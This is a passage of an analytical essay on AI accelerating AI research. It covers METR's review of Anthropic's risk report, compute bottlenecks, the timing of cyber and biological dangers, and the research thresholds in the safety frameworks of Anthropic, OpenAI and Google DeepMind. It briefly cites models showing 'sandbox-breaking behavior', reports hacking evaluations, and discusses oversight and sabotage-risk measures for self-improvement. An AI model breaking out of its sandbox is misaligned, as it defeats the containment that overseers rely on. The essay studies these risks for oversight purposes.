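The doubling is more reliable than the figure itself if staff exaggerate by the same factor in both polls, because the exaggeration then cancels out. But staff could exaggerate more as models improve, because AI then writes more of the programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

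The interviews show more clearly how AI may have helped. One researcher, whose interview Brinsa describes, said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so people left some experiments undone, and that with AI assistance they tried far more ideas. Coding time had therefore been the obstacle for those experiments, and there must have been enough chips to run at least some of them.

That is useful evidence on whether compute holds researchers back, but it comes from one person and probably concerns fairly small experiments. Brinsa makes the opposite point, that an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up can still have to wait for a training run. Ten quick experiments can also produce nothing worth keeping. Faster coding may therefore let researchers run all the small experiments they used to skip without shortening the wait for large ones.

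METR said the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. They would also be consistent with many other figures. A twelvefold gain in personal productivity could double the pace if experiments limit what researchers can achieve, and a threefold gain could nearly double it if experiments don't.

### What METR found about experiment compute

METR looked for limits in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data. It "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" that would prevent further progress in capabilities over the next 12 months. In the same passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR says that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it isn't confident in its current assessment.

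METR's assessment is the best-informed public statement on whether a leading AI company is short of compute for experiments, but it is narrow. A shortage of chips can slow research without preventing progress. Anthropic's models would continue to improve even if its researchers spent half their time waiting for experiments. The finding also covers only one year, during which Anthropic will presumably get more chips.

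Some readers take METR's finding about bottlenecks as evidence that progress could accelerate further. Lorica writes that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent this, and Mowshowitz interprets the finding in much the same way. METR itself concludes that the lack of observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns creates a significant risk of even faster acceleration, though it may be missing important bottlenecks. But the finding is also compatible with progress continuing at twice the old pace for a year without accelerating further.

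We can't tell how METR reached its view, because Anthropic redacted the analysis. An outsider judging whether experiment compute is scarce would want to know how fast it has grown, how long researchers wait for chips to run experiments, and how large an experiment has to be before they trust the result. It would also help to know what information changed METR's mind, in which direction, and whether METR went back and forth about data or about experiment compute.

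METR did not publish separate results for each stage of training, which would also have helped. Researchers may need large trial runs to develop a new pretraining method, but they can make many improvements to later stages using an existing model. If AI had accelerated the later stages much more than pretraining, that would suggest that large experiments were limiting progress.

### Why the figures do not reveal σ

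Limited compute might explain why the twelvefold uplift came with only a 1.9-fold pace. If so, Davidson's formula gives the implied value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, assuming that extra cognitive labour caused the whole acceleration, that experiment compute continued to grow as before, and that labour and compute have equal weights.

The table shows which σ would then produce a pace of 1.9. This is arithmetic, not an estimate of σ. In the rows where only half of progress follows research output, the other half comes from larger training runs and continues at its old pace, so software progress has to be 2.8 times as fast to bring the total to 1.9. The last column shows the pace of progress if cognitive labour doubled again.

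| True uplift | Progress that follows research output | σ | Pace after another doubling of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-fold | All | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 12-fold | Half | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 3-fold | All | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 3-fold | Half | No value fits | – |

If staff are 12 times as productive and all progress follows research output, labour and compute are strong complements. Extra labour could then never make progress more than about 2.1 times as fast as before, and Anthropic would already have almost all of that gain. If the true uplift is threefold, labour and compute are substitutes, and the next doubling of labour would make a large difference.

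No value of σ fits the last row. With equal weights, three times the labour can at most double software progress, even if labour can replace compute perfectly. Something else, such as faster growth in experiment compute, would have to account for the rest.

If the poll's twelvefold uplift were real and all progress followed research output, METR's range for the pace, from 1.3 to 3, would imply a σ between about 0.3 and 0.8. We could then conclude that compute limits what extra labour can achieve. But METR doesn't trust the poll, and Forethought assumes that only half of progress comes from software.

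Even an exact measurement of the uplift might not be enough to determine σ. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, extra labour has to account for a pace of about 1.7 rather than 1.9, and a threefold uplift implies a σ just below 1 rather than 2.7. The estimate also depends on experiment compute. If that had grown to 50% above its old trend, the σ in the first row would fall from 0.5 to about 0.25.

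METR said it saw no strong diminishing returns. This fits the third row better than the first, because labour would have very strong diminishing returns if σ were 0.5. That would be a reason to think the true uplift is well below 12. But METR may have meant that new ideas weren't getting harder to find, which is a separate matter, and readers can't check METR's evidence.

METR's figures are compatible with both a severe compute bottleneck and no bottleneck at all. A company could resolve much of this uncertainty by measuring the uplift in a randomised trial and publishing how its experiment compute has grown.

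### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

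His second reason is somewhat persuasive, because if METR is right that faster progress is dangerous, explaining how to achieve it could make matters worse. His reason also suggests that at least part of the speed-up comes from methods competitors could copy, since a roadmap would be of little use if the only secret were a larger supply of chips. But it's a weaker reason for hiding how scarce experiment compute is. Competitors would learn little about how to build a better model from knowing how long experiments wait to run, or how much experiment compute has grown since an earlier year. Those figures might still be commercially sensitive for a company about to sell shares to the public, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports Anthropic was.

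Brinsa criticises the delay as well as the redactions. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

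Both descriptions were defensible, given how uncertain the estimate was, but a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a much smaller number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

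The assessment surprised some forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, partly because Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. He suggested that Congress ask to see the full report.

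### Whether compute will still bind

METR's findings are consistent with the view that compute will limit progress. AI assistance may have let Anthropic run a backlog of experiments that nobody had had time to code. As that backlog clears and AI agents propose more ideas, researchers will want more chips. Compute for experiments, which was sufficient in October 2026, could then become the main limit on progress, even if the supply keeps growing at its usual rate. METR originally doubted that progress would accelerate markedly because it thought progress depends on growing compute, and that reasoning would then prove right a little later than expected.

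There are two good replies. Better algorithms may reduce the compute each experiment needs, as Davidson argues. Better judgement, of the kind TasteVal measures, may let researchers skip experiments from which they would learn little. Neither helps much if the remaining experiments have to be nearly as large as the final training run.

Anthropic's next few models should provide some evidence on whether compute is about to become the limit. If it is, progress should level off at around twice the old pace while staff report growing productivity gains. If it isn't, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, even if experiment compute grows no faster than before. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently increased again, which would favour the second outcome, but it had only a few months of data on the newest models.

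## Whether cyber and biological dangers arrive sooner

Even if AI models now improve twice as fast as before, dangerous capabilities in other fields won't necessarily arrive in half the time. Models became good at hacking very quickly, probably because hacking uses the same skills as programming, so this danger didn't depend on AI first speeding up research. Biology, however, requires slow laboratory work, which faster AI progress may do little to shorten.

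### How fast models learned to hack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models self-contained tasks that require finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer system. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models, which is less than threefold growth a year. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 AISI put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Two models released later in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, far exceeded both trends. Getting from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, or 23 months at the faster rate. Anthropic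 released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by the following spring Mythos Preview could solve all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, every time.

Six tasks are too few to measure the ability of such models precisely, and AISI had timed few people on them. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without a limit the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a task length. The 4.7-month figure is fairly stable, since leaving out any one model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But AISI couldn't tell whether the two newer models reflected a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

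In December, AISI reported another large advance in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building and securing it, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI said it had no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow. However, these all-or-nothing results can't show how fast ability is growing.

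These results don't mean the models could break into any company. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise a well-protected organisation. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

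### Why a research score can predict hacking ability

To speed up training code, an AI system has to read an unfamiliar program, guess why it behaves as it does, change something, run it and learn from the result. Finding a security flaw takes much the same skills. Both tasks also give quick, clear feedback, because the system can check whether the code runs faster or the attack works. A model that does well on a test of research engineering will therefore probably be good at hacking too, even if it never makes research any faster.

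The trends fit this explanation. AISI describes software engineering as related to cyber skills but broader. It calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to the 4.7 months for cyber tasks. However, two abilities can grow at similar rates without depending on the same skill.

Mythos Preview is a better example. It excelled at both research tests and hacking, although Anthropic didn't think that earlier AI models had sped up its development much. If Anthropic was right, the danger came from ordinary research by people. Anyone who took a high research score as a warning would have been right about the danger but wrong to think that AI speeding up research had caused it.

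A shortage of chips for experiments offers little protection here. It can delay the next model, but hacking with a finished model requires only a little inference compute. Mathur reports that AISI put the median cost of a successful run on Zero Energy at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI wrote in August that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. OODA Loop reports that by September, OpenAI believed the model had reached that level.

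The danger also depends on defenders, who can use the same models. Mozilla has worked with successive Claude models to find flaws in its Firefox browser. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer as saying that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results on the measures of bugs found, so Firefox was not running out of flaws.

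### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Good test scores have been hardest to turn into practical results in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

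Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% is the true rate without AI, the rate with AI could be from about 1.6% to 17%. The results are consistent with AI hindering novices, making no difference or doubling their chances.

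The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The partial results were more favourable to AI. People with AI help got further on nearly every step the researchers tracked, and they mastered growing cells about six days sooner. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The interval is compatible with no effect, but a very large average effect is unlikely for these models and users.

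The participants' behaviour suggests why the models didn't help more. People in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to handle equipment. Those who used AI more were not measurably better at growing cells. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices have trouble noticing such mistakes. Experts might notice them and benefit more from the models.

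AISI's findings are more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that, in tests, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. Writing a plan is only part of the work, which may explain much of the difference from the trial. But AISI also reported that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks.

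The trial also ended in August 2025, so it doesn't measure the effect of the much stronger models of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. But outside a trial, people would also have to find an equipped laboratory and obtain materials, which the participants didn't have to do.

### Where Anthropic's models stood in late 2026

Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, had not crossed CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes the system card on an exercise in which teams used the model on two scientific scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for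 Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants said they couldn't have done the work in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

If the teams had 16 hours and a working day is eight hours, the model let them work about seven times as fast. Yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging whether an idea was new or which technical details mattered. Again, a large productivity gain led to a much smaller gain in the results that matter, and a shortage of chips isn't needed to explain the difference.

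Mowshowitz agreed that the model hadn't crossed the threshold but wanted to know what result would have counted as crossing it. He doubted that the method would give advance warning if a later model overcame these weaknesses all at once. Anthropic's conclusions are also hard to compare over time because its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the threshold.

Anthropic is cautious about biology even below CB-2. According to Help Net Security, Claude Fable 5.2, the widely available version of the same model, blocks most biology research tasks, and organisations have to apply for the less restricted version. Such safeguards can delay the danger even after a model is capable of causing it.

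### Why more chips may not speed up a laboratory

An AI system can test a program in seconds and try again, while a biologist may have to wait days for cells to grow before finding out that an early step went wrong. More chips can help choose a better experiment or analyse its results, but they don't make the cells grow faster.

Slow experiments also keep data scarce. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) explains that today's AI systems need far more examples than people do to learn a new skill, so they are weak in fields with little data. They can learn programming from billions of lines of existing code, but few people have recorded how they handle a pipette or recognise unhealthy cells. Forethought therefore expects that narrow capabilities such as AI research could improve very quickly while abilities in distant fields, perhaps including biology,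 improve much more slowly.

Forethought doesn't expect this delay to last, because it thinks AI researchers will eventually invent a method that needs no more examples than a person does. Such a method could work in many fields, just as one method was enough to master both chess and Go. Companies could then gather the remaining data in a few months.

This is plausible for many office jobs, which are already done on a computer. In biology, a better learning method would reduce the number of experiments needed, but each would take as long as before. A few months may be too short if the missing knowledge requires a long series of experiments that each depend on the last. Robots could run more experiments at once, though someone would have to build and equip the laboratories.

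### How much sooner a danger arrives

Suppose a dangerous capability is 24 months away at the old pace of AI progress. If the pace doubles and stays there, the capability arrives in 12 months. But suppose only half of the work gets faster, for example because the other half takes place in a laboratory, and the slower half can't start until the faster half is finished. The faster half then takes 6 months instead of 12, the slower half still takes 12, and the capability arrives in 18 months.

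In general, if a share f of the work goes s times as fast and the steps have to follow one another, the time is

$$24\left(\frac{f}{s} + 1 - f\right)\ \text{months}$$

This is Amdahl's law again. The table gives the number of months for several paces of AI progress.

| Pace of AI progress | All the work speeds up | Half speeds up | A quarter speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 18 | 21 | 23 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 | 21 |
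| 3 | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 12 | 18 |

METR estimates that Anthropic's scores are growing 1.9 times as fast as before, which is close to the pace of 2 in the second row. If half of the work speeds up, raising the pace from 2 to 3 brings the danger forward by only two months. If the pace stays at 2 but all of the work speeds up, the danger comes six months sooner than if half does. For a danger like this, knowing how much of the work depends on AI progress can matter more than knowing the exact pace.

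The answer also changes if the laboratory work and the AI work can go on at the same time. If the laboratory work takes the full 24 months, faster AI progress doesn't bring the danger forward. If the laboratory work takes 12 months and the AI work takes 24, doubling the pace of AI progress means the danger arrives after 12 months instead of 24, the same as if the laboratory work had sped up too.

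The pace also may not stay constant. If it starts at twice the old pace and doubles every year, progress that would have taken 24 months takes about 9.

### What forecasters expected from a threefold acceleration

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) is a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, on how faster AI progress would affect the world. The participants were 8 experts in AI or AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. METR defined a threefold acceleration as effective compute growing by as large a factor in a two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

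Neither group thought it would learn much if AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering, because many already expected this by 2027. But if AI did better than people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, at 20.5%.

The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups considered the events significantly more likely if progress became three times as fast, but the gap between their estimates didn't narrow. The experts mostly assumed that such an acceleration would mean human-level AI. The superforecasters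 expected technical and physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

The survey is weak evidence about when cyber and biological dangers will arrive. It had only eighteen participants, METR did not choose the experts to be representative, and on several questions their answers differed by factors of a hundred or more. METR also didn't ask when AI would reach a particular level of hacking or biological ability. The survey shows that people can agree fairly well on how likely faster AI progress is and still disagree completely about the danger.

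### Two opposite mistakes

A developer that sees a model's high research score may expect a danger to arrive sooner than it will. Suppose it assumes that the model will double the pace of progress, so it expects a biological danger that was 24 months away to arrive in 12. If experiments need more chips than the company has, progress might be only 1.3 times as fast as before. If half of the remaining work also has to happen in a laboratory, and the model doesn't speed up that half, the danger is still about 21 months away.

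Limits on research compute don't guarantee plenty of time before dangerous capabilities arrive. In hacking, the model that earned the high score may already be dangerous. Better information about how scarce experiment compute is would improve the forecast for biology, but the developer would still need to test hacking directly to learn what the present model can do to a computer network. Those tests have to be hard enough that the model doesn't solve them on the first day.

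A developer could make both mistakes about biology alone. Reviewing literature and analysing data are also useful in AI research, and Anthropic already finds its models very good at these tasks. An expert with a working laboratory may lack only this kind of help, so the danger from such experts could grow with each new model, even while novices still fail at laboratory work.

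## What three safety frameworks measure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous capability levels and the safeguards the company will apply at each one. All three include levels for AI research. Some of these levels depend on what an AI system can do, one on how much it adds to staff output, and the rest on how fast AI capabilities grow. The differences matter because a skilled system won't speed up progress much if experiments need more chips than the company has.

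### The wording in force

Version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated May 26, was the latest listed on its policy page in summer 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The policy's threshold for AI research is that AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean that capabilities grow twice as fast or that researchers are twice as productive. Version 3.1, from April 2, specified the first. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the fourfold uplift that staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview would have met the threshold on the productivity reading, and was only a tenth of what Anthropic thought a doubling of progress would take.

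In 2025, Anthropic's policy had also included a skill threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the first, High, if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the second, Critical, if it is a highly skilled research agent (the leading indicator) or if it leads to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it used to take, sustained for several months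 (the lagging indicator).

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" this framework to cover new safeguards and future models. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it still used the existing framework to classify its Astra model. OpenAI had apparently not published a new version by early December, so the Critical level still has both indicators.

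Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) has an automation level and an acceleration level. A model reaches the automation level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. It reaches the acceleration level if Google's use of it in AI development has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", though Google doesn't define "substantially".

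| Company | Level | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI progress twice as fast | Growth in capabilities |
| OpenAI | High: like an engineer assistant for every researcher | Staff output |
| OpenAI | Critical, leading: a highly skilled research agent | What a system can do |
| OpenAI | Critical, lagging: a model generation in a fifth of the time | Growth in capabilities |
| Google DeepMind | Automation: does a research team's work at similar cost | What a system can do |
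| Google DeepMind | Acceleration: has substantially sped up AI progress | Growth in capabilities |

### If compute limits progress

Suppose an AI system replaces one of Google's research teams at the same cost and gets the same chips for experiments. The system would have reached the automation level, but research would continue at about its old pace. Google recommends very strong security at this level because someone with "adequate computational resources" could use such a model to reach much greater capabilities quickly. A thief with few chips would gain much less, so the reason for the safeguard also depends on compute.

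OpenAI's High level need not mean much acceleration either. If an assistant counts as one more researcher, giving one to every researcher doubles cognitive labour. In Davidson's formula with equal weights, that doubling makes software progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast for any σ between 0.5 and 1. If software accounts for half of AI progress and the other half continues as before, overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast.

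OpenAI may already have passed that amount of help, at least by volume of work. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's claim that AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. Taken literally, this means each researcher has the equivalent of three assistants, which would make overall progress 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. But an agent's day of work may be worth much less than a researcher's, for the same reasons that merged code overstates productivity.

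A threshold that triggers before any acceleration has drawbacks. Google accepts that the security it recommends at the automation level may substantially slow innovation. But an early trigger gives the company time to prepare. When OpenAI tightened its security in the summer of 2026, many research workloads stayed paused for weeks while it moved them to safer systems. An early trigger also helps because a model that can't speed up research may already be dangerous in other ways, as Mythos Preview's hacking ability showed.

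### If compute does not limit progress

A threshold based on growth can trigger only after some of the faster growth has happened, unless the company acts on a forecast. If the pace of progress triples overnight and a company measures it as an average over the past 12 months, the average reaches twice the old pace after six months. By then, the company has made as much progress as it would have made in 18 months at the old pace. If the pace only doubles, the average takes a full year to reach twice the old pace.

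OpenAI's lagging indicator is slower still. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calculates that about three years of progress could accumulate before it triggers, which matches a fivefold pace for seven months. If "several months" means three, the figure is 15 months of progress. OpenAI defines neither the period nor a model generation, as the paper points out.

The table shows how much cognitive labour would have to grow to reach the two numerical growth thresholds, under the same assumptions as before and with no extra experiment compute.

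| Threshold | Software pace needed | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: twice the old pace | 3 | 9-fold | 12-fold | 22-fold |
| OpenAI: five times the old pace | 9 | 81-fold | 500-fold | Impossible |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute (σ) is 0.71, more research labour alone could make progress more than three times as fast, but it could never reach the fivefold pace that triggers OpenAI's lagging indicator. OpenAI would have to rely on its leading indicator to detect any smaller speed-up.

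The critique suggests that OpenAI should instead halt when a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take people two months, as measured by an independent body. A model would probably reach this threshold earlier, but the threshold still measures skill, so a model could reach it without any acceleration in AI progress. Someone would also have to build and check tasks that take people months.

Google tries to reduce the delay with "alert thresholds", which can draw on tests and expert opinion and are meant to warn Google that a model may reach a level before the next assessment. For AI research, Google may also consider how much AI is speeding up its own work. Using these sources together is better than measuring growth alone. However, once a model reaches either level, Google requires the remaining risk to be reduced only before external or high-risk internal use, not before further development.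 The model could therefore keep helping to develop its successors in uses that Google considers low-risk.

### When new chips arrive

Even if progress is slow today, it could speed up after a company gets more chips. Suppose AI has increased a company's cognitive labour twelvefold while its experiment compute has stayed the same, and σ is 0.5. Software progress is then only 1.8 times as fast as before, and overall progress 1.4 times as fast, well below Anthropic's threshold.

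The company then opens a data centre that triples its experiment compute. Software progress rises to 4.8 times the original pace and overall progress to 2.9 times. The extra compute alone makes software progress 2.6 times as fast, compared with only 1.5 times if it had come before AI added so much labour, because the company now has far more good experiments waiting to run. An estimate based on past growth would therefore have understated the effect of the new chips.

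In this example, the company crosses Anthropic's threshold without a new model. Tests of the model would give the same scores before and after, so a company that reassesses the risk only when it has a new model could miss the change. It should also reassess the risk before a large increase in experiment compute, or when a new method greatly reduces the compute that experiments need.

A pause in large training runs can have a similar effect when it ends. In August 2026, OpenAI had its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it ran smaller ones. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's Greek article *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If researchers keep developing ideas during a pause, progress looks slower than their work would justify, then unusually fast when the large runs resume.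 A growth threshold could therefore trigger too late during a pause, or trigger afterwards because of a brief catch-up.

### The dispute over Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gives a minimum speed-up of 1.5 times, which isn't enough to determine whether the company had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote after METR's November report that, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, it looked like the company had already crossed it.

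Cotra's reading is reasonable, but METR used a later baseline than the policy does. Anthropic's threshold refers to the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024, while METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, when reasoning models had probably already sped up progress. If progress in METR's baseline period was 1.3 times as fast as in Anthropic's, METR's figure of 1.9 for benchmark scores becomes about 2.5 relative to Anthropic's baseline.

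Two other differences make it less likely that Anthropic crossed the threshold. The threshold requires AI to have doubled the pace, but METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration implies that AI alone increased the pace by a factor of only about 1.7. The policy is also about AI capabilities in aggregate, which include tasks that are hard to grade, and METR was less sure about those.

METR's range for the true figure, 1.3 to 3, is too wide for even a careful reading of the policy to settle the matter. The analysis Anthropic has said it will publish might narrow the range.

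A company can decide in advance what to do when it can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic found it hard to rule out that a model had crossed its 2025 research threshold, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. A similar rule for acceleration could put the burden of proof on the company, which has the data, by requiring safeguards unless it can show that progress is less than twice as fast as before.

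Outsiders have even less information about OpenAI and Google. According to the critique of OpenAI's threshold, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card that no external evaluator had tested. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that Google, too, relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### Proposals for better measures

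In September 2026, OpenAI proposed common international measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, along with rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review, according to InfoCom's Greek-language article *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed capability thresholds based on perplexity and other tests. Developers could cross each threshold only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards.

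Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity falls gradually as models improve, and developers can calculate it without giving a model any research tasks.

But perplexity misses some of the progress most relevant here. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code. If a chip shortage held back pretraining while later stages of training kept improving, perplexity would make progress look slower than it was. Comparing it with a broader index such as the ECI could reveal the progress it missed.

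In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures, including how much less compute it takes each year to reach a given level of performance, how companies divide their compute, how researchers spend their time, and how many researchers there are. They would also track oversight, for instance by counting the errors that people miss in AI-written work. They recommend using the measures together, since each can mislead on its own.

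They also warn that AI could automate almost everything except one task, such as setting the research direction, with little effect on progress. If AI learned that task, progress could speed up dramatically while most measures of automation hardly changed. Scarce experiment compute could hide the value of AI labour in the same way. Many of the measures also detect automation only after it has happened, so they share the weakness of growth thresholds.

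### Detecting a shortage of chips

None of the 14 measures directly shows whether researchers are short of chips for experiments. The efficiency measure shows how fast algorithms improve but not why. Compute's share of research spending rises if a company needs more experiments, but also if it replaces staff with AI systems. Software that tracks researchers' time could miss a shortage, because people usually do something else while they wait.

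Chan and colleagues suggest separately reporting the number of researchers, the compute used for experiments, and the compute used by AI systems inside the company. Dividing experiment compute by the number of researchers gives experiment compute per researcher. If that ratio falls while AI makes each researcher more productive, a compute shortage is more likely, though not certain, since researchers may be learning more from each run.

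Queueing time would be more direct evidence. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one machine and jobs that arrive at random, the average wait is

$$\text{wait} = \frac{u}{1-u} \times \text{average length of a job}$$

where u is the share of the time the machine is busy. At 80% the wait is four times the length of a job, and at 90% it is nine times. An increase of only an eighth in the number of experiments therefore more than doubles the wait. Real clusters have many machines and shorter waits, but the wait still rises steeply as they fill up. It could give a warning while the number of completed experiments was still growing.

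A company can also hide a shortage from this measure by giving each team a fixed compute budget, because teams then drop ideas that exceed their budget and no queue forms. So the company should also record how many promising experiments it turns down for lack of chips. If a queue does form, the company would also need to check that useless runs launched by agents aren't causing it.

The most informative version would report waiting times separately for small and large experiments. If small experiments start within minutes but those close in size to the main training run wait for weeks, more AI labour can still speed up work on methods that small experiments can test. Methods that researchers can test only at large scale would have to wait for chips.

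Chan and colleagues rate a breakdown of compute use as highly sensitive, because competitors could learn about a company's resources and productivity from it. They suggest that companies report it confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the industry. Companies already track their compute closely to control costs, so collecting the figures should be fairly easy. But a severe shortage at one company might not show in an industry total if another company had spare chips, so regulators would still need each company's figures. Randomised trials or careful surveys of research managers could then test whether more chips would speed up the work.
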